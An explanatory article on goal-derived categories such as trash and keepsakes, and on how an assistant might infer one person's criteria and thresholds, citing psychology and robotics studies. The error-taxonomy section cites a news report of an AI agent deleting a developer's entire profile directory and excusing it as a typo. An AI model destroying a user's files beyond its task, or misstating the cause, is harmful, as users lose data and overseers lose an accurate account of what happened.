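# How an assistant can learn what one person counts as trash, a keepsake or any other category defined by use

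## Categories defined by what a thing is for

A goal-derived category is a set of things that belong together because they serve somebody's purpose. Examples include keepsakes, trash, gifts for a colleague and things to pack for a week in the mountains. Psychologists contrast these with taxonomic categories such as birds, furniture or reptiles, whose members share many features that tend to occur together. The distinction matters to anyone building an assistant, whether a program that clears out old files or a robot that tidies a living room, because an instruction like "throw out the trash" relies on a goal-derived category without specifying what belongs in it. What belongs differs between people, and for any one person it changes with what they are doing.

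### Birds, and things to save in a fire

Features in nature tend to occur together. An animal with feathers is far more likely to fly and build a nest than to swim and have gills, so a child who sees enough birds can learn the category by looking. Psychologists call this pattern the correlational structure of the environment, and goal-derived categories don't follow it. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the standard example of things to take from one's home during a fire, which include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. The dog shares many features with other mammals, many of which are outside the category, and almost none with the stereo, which is in it. The entry on ad hoc categories in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, has a later version of the example with children, pets and family heirlooms, whose one shared feature is that they are invaluable. Inspecting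 an heirloom won't reveal that feature, because it is a relation between the heirloom and its owner.

An ad hoc category is a goal-derived category that someone makes up on the spot for a new goal and has not yet established in memory. Repeated use establishes it. Someone holding a first garage sale has to think afresh about what to sell, but after several more sales the category comes to mind ready-made. Some goal-derived categories matter so much to a culture that they get their own word. OECS gives the example of "food", a category that takes a different form for each person and includes things from separate taxonomic categories, such as apples, salmon and baked goods, because people can eat them. "Trash" and "keepsake" seem to be words of this kind. Having a single common noun makes such a category seem as settled as "bird", so two people can use the word "trash" all their lives without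 noticing that they would throw away different things from the same drawer.

A thing can belong to many goal-derived categories, so an assistant can't look up a single one for it. A chair, in Barsalou's examples, can be emergency firewood, something to stand on, a gift or a doorstop. People don't think of all these categories whenever they see a chair, which would be distracting. Their current goal brings the relevant one to mind. An assistant can therefore learn very little about whether an owner wants an object kept just by recognising the object, which software now does well.

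Some psychologists hold that every concept, even "bird", is ad hoc because the mind builds it a little differently each time. The OECS entry accepts this variability but treats it as separate from whether a category cuts across the correlational structure, meaning the way features tend to occur together in the world. The distinction is useful for sorting other people's belongings because the items that belong in "keep" change from person to person, while a farmer and a city dweller who picture different birds will still agree that a pigeon is one.

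### A box of six things

Ruth has a cardboard box that holds a concert ticket stub, a child's drawing, a grandparent's chipped mug, a paid electricity bill, a spare phone cable and a dead battery. If she is moving to a smaller flat, she keeps the stub, the drawing and the mug, since each reminds her of somebody and none takes up much room. She doesn't keep the cable because she has three others. In another year, with the same six things in the box, she is preparing her tax return. She works from home and claims part of her electricity, so she wants to keep only the bill out on the table.

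Owen is also moving, and his box holds the same kinds of things, including his child's drawing and his grandmother's mug. He keeps the ticket stub because he writes about concerts for a living and claims his tickets as an expense. He keeps the cable because he will use it. He has photographed the drawing, which is enough for him, and he sees no point in a mug he can't drink from.

| | Ruth, moving | Ruth, tax return | Owen, moving | Owen, tax return |
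|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket stub | keep | | keep | keep |
| Child's drawing | keep | | | |
| Chipped mug | keep | | | |
| Paid bill | | keep | | |
| Phone cable | | | keep | |
| Dead battery | | | | |

The extension of a word is the set of things it picks out for a given person on a given occasion. Here "keep" has four extensions. The stub is in three of them, but Ruth keeps it as a memory and Owen keeps it as a receipt. An assistant that had seen only the two stubs go into the two moving boxes might suppose that Ruth and Owen think alike. The battery is in none of the extensions, so watching Ruth discard it would teach an assistant almost nothing about how she separates things to keep from things to discard.

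The purpose also affects what happens to the things outside the set. When Ruth moves, she throws away whatever she does not keep, but when she does her taxes, she puts the drawing back in the box. An assistant that treated "not kept" as "trash" would do fairly well during the move but would throw away the drawing at tax time.

### Criteria, thresholds and good examples

A criterion is what a person uses to decide whether something belongs in a category. Ruth's criterion during the move is sentimental value, and at tax time it is whether a piece of paper supports a figure on the form. A threshold is how strongly a thing must meet the criterion to count. If Ruth were moving to a larger flat, she might also keep the stub from a concert she barely remembers, because she would apply the same criterion with a lower threshold. According to the OECS entry on vagueness (the lack of precise boundaries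 in a word's meaning), people can legitimately differ on both. A sixteen-year-old and a fifty-year-old put the start of "old" at different ages. With a word such as "good" or "intelligent", people must also choose which qualities matter and how to weigh them.

One simple way to write this down is to say that a thing x belongs to the extension when

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … ≥ t

where each f measures how much of one criterion x has, each w is the weight the person gives that criterion, and t is the threshold. The weights and the threshold belong to a person on an occasion. Ruth's tax return sets the weight on sentimental value to zero.

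The formula makes the boundary look sharper than it usually is. The OECS entry illustrates this with "tall", using a threshold that varies between judgments in a bell curve centered on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A height of 175 cm then counts as tall about 16% of the time, 180 cm half the time and 185 cm about 84% of the time, so the probability rises gradually with height. The boundary for keepsakes is surely no sharper. If Ruth would keep a certain mug on Monday and give it away on Friday, the best prediction an assistant can make is a probability, and watching her for longer may not turn that into a yes or a no.

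Membership is also different from typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a thing to be. Dolphins are fully mammals, but people judge them to be poorer examples than dogs. In taxonomic categories, typical members are close to the central tendency, meaning the average or most common features of the members. This is little help with Ruth's keepsakes, because a ticket stub, a drawing and a mug have no useful average. A better guide is the ideal, the feature value a member should have to serve the goal best, even if few or no members have it. Zero calories is the ideal for foods to eat on a diet, though hardly any food reaches it. For a keepsake in a small flat, the ideal might be something irreplaceable that takes up no space. Barsalou found by experiment that even categories people have just made up have better and worse members in this sense.

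### What the assistant has to predict

The assistant's task can now be put exactly. Given a word, a person, a context and a little evidence, it must predict the word's extension, that is, which of the things in front of it this person would count as members on this occasion. For each thing x it needs

P(x ∈ E | w, u, c, D)

the probability that x falls in the extension E, given the word w, the person u, the context c and the evidence D. The evidence may be a few things the person sorted earlier, the things already in their places, or a passing remark. Six objects allow 2⁶ = 64 different "keep" sets, and twenty objects allow more than a million. Nobody will answer enough questions to rule these out one at a time, so an assistant has to assume that some criterion lies behind the person's choices and try to find it.

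An assistant has to infer what belongs in a category only when no one has recorded it. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for household robots, what goes in a bag depends on who is leaving and why, but the household's stored memory already records that Emma needs her wallet and power bank when she works away from home. The same memory holds the rules for sorting waste. The robot doesn't have to infer either one, though finding the right entry and acting on it is still hard.

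*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) formally states a problem close to this one. The system it describes learns from a handful of arrangements that one user has made in one environment, looks at the current, half-arranged scene, and then assigns each remaining object to a surface or leaves it unplaced. Collin and Ayub assume that the right arrangement is specific to the user. For example, one person keeps things in sight for fear of forgetting them, while another displays what they love and hides the rest. But their formulation defines an environment as a room with its furniture and has no symbol for the user's purpose. Ruth packing and Ruth doing her taxes at the same table would count as the same user in the same environment, and the system could distinguish the two occasions only by the objects already laid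 out.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) shows that ignoring the concepts a person is using can also make a system systematically wrong about what that person values. The paper studies inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. For example, an assistant that has the concept "souvenir" but not "deductible expense" might see Owen put the stub in an envelope, conclude that he is sentimental, and save his grandmother's mug. The paper proposes inferring concepts and values jointly, and reports experiments in which people reasoned about others in much that way.

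### Three ways to fail

Suppose that Ruth, on moving day, finds her grandparent's mug in the bin. She can't tell from this alone which of three mistakes the assistant made. It may have had the wrong meaning, taking "keep" to cover undamaged, useful things, which excluded the chipped mug. It may have had the right meaning, knowing that she keeps whatever belonged to her family, but applied it wrongly because it mistook this mug for one from a supermarket. Or it may have understood everything but made an execution slip, picking up the mug when it reached for the battery.

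Research on human error makes similar distinctions. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and set aside errors in choosing the goal. James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, separates slips from applying a bad rule and from misapplying a good one, as when a doctor in a flu epidemic mistakes a child's meningitis for flu. Reason also reprints an example of a slip from the *Spectator* of 1711. Will Honeycombe picked up an odd pebble by the Thames, meaning to give it to a friend. A little later he took out his watch to check the time, then threw the watch into the river and put the pebble in his pocket, although there was nothing wrong with his idea of what was worth keeping.

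The older terms do not fit perfectly. Norman counts misreading the situation as a source of slips, but an assistant that thinks Ruth is moving when she is doing her taxes has the wrong meaning of "keep", because the meaning depends on the occasion. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate work to AI agents, distinguishes between a plan that diverges from the task and a departure from the expected procedure while carrying it out. Real incidents can be hard to classify under any scheme. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent apologized with "Sorry, typo", but it had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup, which is closer to a misapplied category than to a slip.

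None of the three failures requires bad intentions. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, and points out that such an AI can still misunderstand an instruction or not know the person's preferences. It might buy apples for someone because it doesn't know they prefer oranges, and the mistake with the mug is of the same kind.

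It helps to keep the failures apart because they need different repairs. More examples from Ruth can correct a wrong rule but won't fix a clumsy gripper. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) tested a robot that put away objects according to one person's example placements, and measured each stage separately over 240 objects. The overhead camera located 92.5% of them. The classifier named the right category for 95.5% of those, the language model then chose the right destination and way of handling for the named category every time, and the arm carried out the action for 96.2%. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall success rate of 85.0%, with all of the losses coming from seeing and handling.

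That does not mean the robot's language model always had the meaning right. On a text-only benchmark, it placed 91.2% of new objects correctly using rules it had inferred from examples, and 97.5% using rules written by a human. If the human's rule captures the right meaning, then getting the meaning wrong accounts for about six percentage points of error, and applying the rule wrongly accounts for the remaining two and a half. The model was a version of GPT-3, which has long since been overtaken, so these shares are out of date, but the method of separating them is still valid. The benchmark also tests general categories, such as clothes and toys, more than categories based on function, such as winter clothes and summer clothes. General categories play a part in 86 of its 96 scenarios and function in only 24, though the model did slightly better on the scenarios that involved function (93.9%)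 than on those that involved general categories (91.0%).

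## What gives a use-based category its structure

To find the rule behind Ruth's choices, an assistant needs some idea of what kind of rule to look for. The best-known account of categories works well for furniture but badly for keepsakes. In that account, things belong together because they are alike, and the best examples are the ones most like the rest.

### Family resemblance

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) takes its central idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word refers to need not have any one element in common. If letters stand for features, the items AB, BC, CD and DE have a family resemblance because each shares a feature with at least one other, even though no feature is common to all four.

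To find out whether ordinary categories are like this, Rosch and Mervis gave 400 psychology students the names of everyday things and 90 seconds to list the attributes of each. The things came from six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with 20 in each, from good examples such as a chair to poor ones such as a telephone. In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 things, and in the other two none did. Most of these shared attributes didn't distinguish their category from others, since "you eat it", for example, is true of all fruit but also of bread.

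They then gave each attribute a score, n(a), equal to the number of things in the category that had it. The family resemblance of a thing x is the sum of the scores of its attributes:

FR(x) = Σ n(a), for every attribute a that x has

People had rated the things with high totals as the best examples. In later experiments with invented categories of letter strings, people learned the strings with the strongest family resemblance more easily and identified them faster.

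Rosch and Mervis connected this to cue validity, the number of times a cue occurs with one category divided by the number of times it occurs with all the relevant categories. Among animals, feathers have a cue validity of nearly 1 for "bird". In Ruth's box on moving day, "made of paper" has a cue validity of 2/3 for "keep", because she keeps the stub and the drawing but not the bill. It would be far lower over her whole flat, with its newspapers and envelopes.

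### Good and bad members without resemblance

Barsalou found in 1983 that categories such as things to save from a fire have good and bad examples, even though their members don't resemble one another. Resemblance therefore can't be the only source of good and bad examples. In the first experiment, twelve students read short stories that each set up a goal. In one, a man has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas and needs ways to avoid being killed. The students circled which of six options belonged in the category, then ranked all six from best example to worst.

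Some of the sets included doubtful options, such as moving to Reno. Agreement about membership, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged .97 in the sets without doubtful options and .79 in the sets with them. Five doubtful options, with an average agreement of .17, caused the whole drop. Yet the students agreed about the ranking as well in the doubtful sets (.92) as in the clear ones (.88), so they could put the options in the same order and still disagree about which ones belonged in the category.

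A second experiment compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones such as birds and tools. Two students' typicality ratings correlated about as well for the ad hoc categories (.56 on average) as for the common ones (.50). But students agreed less when recalling examples of ad hoc categories. When 20 students each wrote down the first four examples that came to mind, the 80 answers contained about 20 different items for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one. In a follow-up with a 15-second limit, students produced an average of 5.67 examples of a common category and 4.22 of an ad hoc one. This suggests that a person might judge things well when they see them but leave many of them out of a list made from memory.

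Some of these categories had better and worse members even though they had a strict test for membership. Milk and coffee both have a smell, but coffee has more of it. A basketball and a sailboat both float, but a basketball spends much less of its time afloat. Barsalou attributed this to people comparing each thing with their concept of the category and judging closer matches more typical. That leaves open what the concept contains when the members have so little in common.

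### Ideals and past use

*Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories* (Barsalou, 1985) tests three possible sources of typicality. The first two are ideals and central tendency, which is much the same as family resemblance. The third is frequency of instantiation, or how often a person has met the thing as a member of that category. Ruth handles her phone cable every day, but never as a keepsake, so its frequency of instantiation in "keepsakes" is zero.

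The first experiment used 74 students and 18 categories, half taxonomic and half goal-derived. The three predictors overlap, since people tend to make frequent use of things that serve a purpose well. Barsalou therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely typicality follows one predictor when the other two are held fixed. A replication looked at the correlations within individual people.

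| | Central tendency | Ideals | Frequency of instantiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic categories | .71 | .45 | .36 |
| Goal-derived categories | .05 | .44 | .51 |
| Goal-derived categories, within persons | −.15 | .51 | .60 |

The square of a predictor's partial correlation gives the share it accounts for of the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained. In taxonomic categories, central tendency accounts for about half of the variation left unexplained by ideals and frequency. In goal-derived categories, central tendency accounts for only 0.25%, while ideals account for 19% and frequency for 26%.

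The last row matters most to an assistant that serves one person, because ideals could predict a group's average ratings without predicting any one member's. Both ideals and frequency predicted ratings slightly better within persons than for the group as a whole. The figure for central tendency is slightly negative, so an assistant has no reason to rely on the average, but the figure is too small to justify treating unusual things as better members.

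Frequency is the easier of the two useful predictors to observe, because an assistant can count how often Ruth has kept ticket stubs. But counting won't help with her grandparent's mug, since she has only one and may never have had to decide about it. To classify things like that, the assistant needs to know what purpose the category serves.

### Where the mug lands

Ruth's box shows how much the two kinds of ranking can differ. Suppose an assistant watches her keep the stub, the drawing and the mug on moving day, and records only what a camera could show. It notes five attributes of the kept things. Two of the three are paper, two are flat and two have writing or a picture on them. The plain mug would break if dropped, and it has a handle. Rosch and Mervis's method gives the first three attributes a score of 2 each and the last two a score of 1. The last column of the table is an invented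 rating, from 0 to 10, of how much Ruth would mind losing each thing for good.

| | Attributes shared with the kept things | Resemblance | Personal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's drawing | paper, flat, writing or picture | 6 | 10 |
| Ticket stub | paper, flat, writing or picture | 6 | 6 |
| Paid bill | paper, flat, writing or picture | 6 | 1 |
| Chipped mug | breakable, handle | 2 | 9 |
| Dead battery | writing or picture | 2 | 0 |
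| Phone cable | none | 0 | 1 |

The paid bill ties for first in resemblance, and the mug ties with the dead battery, which has a brand name printed on it. The mug ranks second in personal value. Any threshold between 1 and 6 on personal value separates what Ruth keeps from what she doesn't. No threshold on resemblance can, because any threshold low enough to include the mug, which she keeps, also includes the bill and the battery, which she doesn't.

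Even this overstates how well resemblance works, because the mug's own handle counted towards its score. If the assistant had seen only the stub and the drawing go into the moving box and had to predict what Ruth would do with the mug, the mug would score 0 and the battery would still score 2.

### The same things under another name

Correlations alone don't show that ideals cause people to rank things as they do. Barsalou's second experiment in the 1985 paper addressed this by varying the context but not the exemplars. Students learned about a set of invented people, described either as physical education teachers or as "Q programmers". The teacher label suggests an ideal, because people expect such a teacher to be physically active, while "Q programmer" suggests nothing in particular. Students given the teacher label graded the people by how close they came to the ideal, and students given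 the other label graded the same people by how close they came to the average.

So people may use central tendency when they don't know what a category is for. An assistant that sees a pile of Ruth's things without knowing why she made it is in the same position as the students with the Q programmers. Telling it "these are for the accountant" would change which things in the pile count as good examples.

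Context can move the boundary of a category as well as its best examples. In *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like containers of various proportions and asked what each one was. As the containers got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", with no sharp break. When asked to imagine the same containers full of mashed potato, people began to say "bowl" at narrower widths. Labov's definition of "cup" reflects this by allowing the ratio of depth to width to stray further from 1 if, for example, the container has a handle or people use it for hot liquids. In a passage quoted in *Word Meanings*, Labov remarks that words shift their meanings but the objects they must apply to "shift with even greater rapidity".

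### Trees, for people who work with them

Purposes matter in taxonomic categories too. Ideals had a partial correlation of .45 with typicality in these categories, and they can matter more for people who use the things being categorized. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 20 students and 24 Chicago-area tree experts (landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers) to rate how good an example of "tree" each of 48 species was. The experts considered very tall trees the best examples, rather than trees of average height. They considered weeds the worst, meaning trees that drop branches, clog gutters or come up where nobody wants them. The white oak ranked first, and the tree of heaven, which grows out of cracks in sidewalks, ranked 41st.

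With other factors held fixed, the experts' ratings had a partial correlation of −.59 with weediness, .54 with height and .35 with closeness to the average tree. The paper describes these figures as percentages of variance, but they need squaring first, which gives about 35%, 29% and 12%. Leaving closeness to the average tree out of the full statistical model lowered the share of variance explained only from 69% to 65%. The students' ratings depended almost entirely on whether they knew the tree, or seemed to. They ranked the Amur maple first although few had heard of it, probably because they had heard of maples.

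The professions also differed. Weediness mattered to all three, but height reliably predicted the ratings of only landscapers and taxonomists, not maintenance workers. Still, the ratings of any two professions correlated at .75 to .81, so a model of one group would have predicted the others' ratings fairly well.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence that purposes shape categories. First, Lynch and colleagues added height as a predictor after noticing that it seemed to matter, and they could not name a goal that height serves. They considered shade, but their experts hardly ever mentioned it. Second, the weediness scores came from an earlier sorting task by the same experts, so the study partly shows that people who call a tree a weed also call it a poor tree.

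People can also come to see extreme examples as typical without special knowledge of what a category is for. Davis and Love (2008), in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, propose that this happens when people learn to tell one category from another. Suppose someone learning which foods suit a diet starts with one mental average for diet foods and another for other foods. When they put a borderline food in the wrong group, they correct the mistake by moving the two averages apart. After enough corrections, the average diet food they remember has fewer calories than the real average.

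In one test of this, 188 students learned four categories of rectangle that differed in height and in the position of a line. Some students only had to choose between categories that differed on one of these dimensions. The true averages of neighbouring categories were 6 mm apart. When students who had learned the task later reconstructed the average member of each category, they placed it 1.74 mm too far from the competing category on the dimension they had needed. On the dimension they had not needed, they erred by 0.74 mm in the other direction. The model does not predict this second error, though other theories of memory do. *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* reports similar distortions for energy sources and political categories, produced just by changing which answers people could choose from.

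If sorting belongings works the same way, Ruth's idea of a typical keepsake will depend partly on what she has been separating keepsakes from. After a week of choosing between "keep" and "throw away", she may describe a typical keepsake as more precious than most of the things she kept. An assistant that used her description as the minimum standard would then throw away things she wanted to keep.

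### What typicality ratings leave out

Barsalou chose a single ideal for each category, by intuition. A poor choice would make ideals look less important than they are, and many purposes involve more than one ideal. Ruth wants things that are irreplaceable but also small, because she lives in a small flat. So .44 is better read as a measure of how well one plausible guess at the ideal performed than of how much purposes matter. An assistant that learned a person's actual ideals might do better.

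The participants were also students, judging categories that psychologists had picked. The study of tree experts suggests that people with years of practical experience rely more on ideals. Most people have a lifetime's experience with their own possessions, so ideals plausibly matter at least as much in sorting a home as they did in Barsalou's data, though none of these studies tested people on things they owned.

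Kim and Murphy (2011) challenge the role of ideals more directly in *Ideals and Category Typicality*. They asked people to judge descriptions of items, such as an addictive and a non-addictive cigarette, from different points of view, including those of a smoker and a company making anti-smoking kits. The point of view changed which cigarette people called ideal, but not which they called typical. Across their studies, people treated average members as the representative ones even in goal-based categories.

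Part of the disagreement may be about the word "typical", which can mean either "usual" or "a good example". If so, the disagreement matters less to an assistant than to a psychologist. Ruth might well say that a typical keepsake is a photograph, because most people's keepsakes are photographs, and still save the mug first. An assistant that asked her for a typical keepsake could get an honest answer and learn little about her criterion.

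People draw stronger conclusions about a whole category from a typical member than from an odd one. But Rein, Goldwater and Markman point out in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* that most of the research behind this finding used categories whose average members were also their most typical. That research therefore gives an assistant little guidance on whether to generalise from the keepsake Ruth treasures most or from a more ordinary one.

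Above all, typicality alone doesn't determine whether something belongs to a category. In the earlier formula, ideals help to identify the criteria f and their weights w, and so the order in which a person would rank things, but they don't determine the threshold t. This is why Roy's advisers could agree on the order of his options and disagree about Reno. An assistant that had learned Ruth's ranking perfectly would still need some evidence of her threshold.

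### Reasons and resemblances

Giving the assistant better attributes to compare may not be enough to make resemblance work, because it also has to know how much each one counts. Suppose the assistant learns which things remind Ruth of somebody. All three kept things do, so sharing this attribute adds 3 points. The drawing and the stub rise to 9 and the mug to 5, but the bill still has 6. The mug overtakes the bill only if the new attribute counts for more than the others. If it counts double, the mug scores 8. Similarity scores from a language model draw on much more than looks, as the section "Starting from other people's categories" discusses, but using them still requires some way to decide which similarities matter for the purpose.

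Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin (1985) made this objection in general form in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*. Any two things have endless attributes in common. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than a tonne, and both exist on Earth. Similarity can't explain a category until something determines which attributes count, and Murphy and Medin argue that people's theories do this. By a theory they mean any set of beliefs about how things work and why. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, others may conclude that the guest is drunk because that would explain the jump, even if jumping into pools in clothes wasn't on their mental list of what drunk people do.

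On this view, Ruth's keepsakes belong together because she keeps them for a shared reason, such as wanting to stay connected to people she loves. That reason can cover things that look unlike anything she has kept before, such as a pebble from a beach holiday with her sister. It also explains why the bill doesn't belong with them, despite being paper. But it is easy to invent a wrong reason. Owen keeps his ticket stub because he needs the receipt, but "he loved the concert" would explain it equally well. Murphy and Medin's account gives no formula for choosing between such explanations, so an assistant that reasons this way has to test its explanation against other things the person does.

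The view that every concept is ad hoc, mentioned earlier, gives context even more influence. Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan (2015) defend it in *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts*, arguing that a concept seems stable only because one occasion is often much like the last. There is good evidence that context matters even for ordinary categories. In *The Effect of Context on the Structure of Categories*, Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben (1983) found that people ranked tea above milk as an example of a drink when they read about a mid-morning break, but milk above tea when they read about a truck driver having a doughnut.

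Barsalou argued in the 1980s that all concepts vary in this way, and does not dispute it now, but still reserves "ad hoc" for categories that cut across the correlational structure. In Roth and Shoben's result, tea and milk changed places in the ranking, but both were still drinks. When Ruth turns from packing to her tax return, category membership itself changes, because the bill becomes a thing to keep out on the table and the drawing stops being one.

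The two kinds of change are not always clearly distinct. "Cup" is an ordinary noun for an ordinary kind of object, but in Labov's experiment people called some cups bowls when they imagined them holding mashed potato. An assistant therefore can't assume that only words like "trash" and "keepsake" depend on the occasion. If someone asks it to put the cups away, which objects they mean may depend on what they have been eating.

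## How people differ, and how one person varies

Ruth and Owen pack different things because they have different criteria, but two people with the same criterion can also disagree because their thresholds differ. People disagree in both ways about everyday nouns. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré imagine three people discussing whether chess and hiking are sports. One thinks sports are competitive and gamelike. The other two think sports take physical effort, but they can still disagree about whether hiking takes enough.

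If an assistant has the right criterion but the wrong threshold, it will misjudge only things near Ruth's boundary. It can correct all those mistakes by adjusting one number, which it can find by asking a few well-chosen questions. An assistant with the wrong criterion can misjudge anything in the box, including the things she cares about most.

### The same questions a month later

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 things belonged to a named category, then asked them again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical the things were. In both sessions, the first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with one another and changed their answers mostly on things of middling typicality, such as bookends. Verheyen and colleagues report that 17% of answers went against the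 majority and 12% changed between sessions.

In *A probabilistic threshold model*, Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010) describe the parachute as a hard case from the same data. When asked whether it is a vehicle, students said yes 52% of the time, and 30% of them gave a different answer when asked again a month later. Two students picked at random would disagree about half the time (2 × 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.50). One student's two answers disagreed less often than that, so some of the difference between students was lasting. Still, an assistant that had recorded each student's first answer as settled would have been wrong about nearly a third of them by the second time they were asked.

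### A threshold on a scale

James Hampton's threshold theory accounts for this pattern. A person judges how similar a thing is to their idea of the category, and counts it as a member if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Thresholds differ between people, and one person's threshold may move from one occasion to the next. A chair passes almost anyone's threshold for furniture and a cucumber passes nobody's, so people disagree only about the things in between. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, tested the idea on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that the proportion of people who counted a thing as a member rose with its typicality along an S-shaped curve. The exceptions were mostly things that people didn't know well, things merely associated with the category, and things that don't look like what they are.

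Hampton uses "similarity" to mean more than the resemblance that failed to sort Ruth's box. It can include a thing's function and origin. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) adds closeness to an ideal for categories that have one, so the scale for Ruth's keepsakes can be personal value.

Hampton's own example is the notes of a piano. The lowest notes are clearly not high and the top ones clearly are, but people might still rate each note a better example of "high note" than the one below it, right up to the last key. Typicality would then keep rising after membership has levelled off, though both depend on pitch. Hampton uses the example to answer Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith, who had argued that typicality and membership must reflect different mental processes, since robins and penguins are equally birds but not equally typical. By Hampton's reasoning, Ruth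 can be sure she would keep both the drawing and the mug and still know which she would save first.

Categories, too, can have higher or lower thresholds. In an experiment by Lance Rips that Hampton discusses, people imagined objects halfway between two categories, such as a disc midway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza. Most people (69%) judged such objects more similar to the category that varies less, here the quarter, but most (63%) put them in the more variable category, here pizza. Hampton's explanation is that a thing must match a coin closely to count as a coin, but can differ more from a typical pizza and still count as a pizza. Later researchers obtained the result only when participants thought aloud, so it is somewhat fragile. Still, it is a reason not to sort each thing into whichever category it most resembles. If Ruth throws away only what is plainly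 worthless, a torn envelope in a grandparent's handwriting may not be trash to her, even if it is more like the things in her bin than the things in her moving box.

### Adding chance to the threshold

In Hampton's original theory, a person whose threshold stays put always gives the same answer, so a changed answer means a moved threshold. The theory doesn't explain why a month should move it. The 2010 paper by Verheyen and colleagues replaces the sharp cut with a probability. It borrows the Rasch model, which comes from aptitude testing, where it estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that person p counts thing i as a member is

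P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(βᵢ − θₚ)))

where βᵢ is the thing's position on the scale, θₚ is the person's threshold and α sets how steeply the chance rises. A thing exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of a yes. In terms of the earlier formula, β takes the place of the weighted sum of criteria and θ takes the place of t, but passing the threshold now makes a yes likely rather than certain. A person's answers can therefore vary although nothing about the person has changed.

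The next table applies the formula to the box, with α set to 1. Ruth's positions are the invented ratings of personal value from the previous section. Owen's are invented ratings of how useful he finds each thing (9 for the cable, 8 for the stub, 2 for the bill, 1 for the drawing and the mug, 0 for the battery), with a threshold of 5.

| Chance of "keep" | Ruth, threshold 5 | Ruth, threshold 8 | Owen, threshold 5 |
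|---|---|---|---|
| Child's drawing | 99% | 88% | 2% |
| Chipped mug | 98% | 73% | 2% |
| Ticket stub | 73% | 12% | 95% |
| Paid bill | 2% | under 1% | 5% |
| Phone cable | 2% | under 1% | 98% |
| Dead battery | 1% | under 1% | 1% |

If Ruth went through the box on two separate days with a threshold of 5, she would have about a 39% chance (2 × 0.73 × 0.27) of contradicting herself about the stub and about a 1% chance of doing so about the drawing. McCloskey and Glucksberg's pattern thus appears even though her threshold stays the same.

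If Ruth adopted a higher threshold, as she might for an even smaller flat, all her figures would fall but the things would stay in the same order. Owen's criterion changes the order. If we ignore chance, a fixed order of six things without ties allows only seven "keep" sets (nothing, the top thing, the top two and so on), so an assistant that knew the order would have seven possibilities to consider instead of 64. And if two people share an order, one of them keeps everything the other keeps. Of the drawing and the cable, Ruth keeps only the drawing and Owen only the cable, so no two thresholds on a single order could produce both boxes.

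### Groups with different orders

Researchers can't observe people's criteria, but reversals of this kind show up in their answers. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, looked for them in the answers of 250 Leuven students about eight categories of 24 things each. Their mixture model assumes that the students fall into hidden groups. Each group g has its own positions for the things, and each person in the group still has a personal threshold:

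P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_g(β_gi − θₚ)))

The researchers estimated from the answers who belonged to which group. They used a statistical penalty for complexity so that they would not add another group to explain every oddity.

Verheyen and Storms needed only one group of students to model the answers about fruits, vegetables and furniture. They needed two groups for fish, insects, sports and tools, and three for sciences. For sports, the students split 51% to 49%. One group placed darts far above hiking (darts 0.38, hiking −1.25), and the other did the reverse (darts −0.95, hiking 0.45). A model with only one group made predictions for darts and hiking that fell between the two groups' answers and fitted neither. An assistant that learns from its average user could likewise make predictions that don't fit any group of users.

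Even so, the two groups' positions for sports correlated at .91, and no two groups in any category correlated below .73. People with different criteria agree about most things. An assistant could therefore watch Ruth make many choices without seeing one that distinguishes her criterion from somebody else's.

These were ordinary nouns. *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models* (Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms, 2015) applied the same method to ten goal-derived and ad hoc categories, with 254 students. Four categories, including things to take to the beach, needed only one group of students, and six needed more. For things to rescue from a burning house, the larger group was more likely to choose letters, pictures and heirlooms, and the smaller group clothing, car keys and a phone. Other students had rated the same things on various ideals. The larger group's order followed the ratings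 for "important" and "valuable", and the smaller group's followed those for "necessary". This difference is close to the one between Ruth and Owen. For ways to travel between Brussels and London, one group's order followed comfort and the other's followed speed.

In the groups the researchers could interpret, the best single ideal accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the things' positions, far more than ideals explained in Barsalou's 1985 data. The comparison favors the newer figure because the researchers could pick the best of several ideals for each group and did not hold frequency of instantiation fixed. Still, the difference is consistent with the earlier suspicion that Barsalou's figures understated how much purposes matter.

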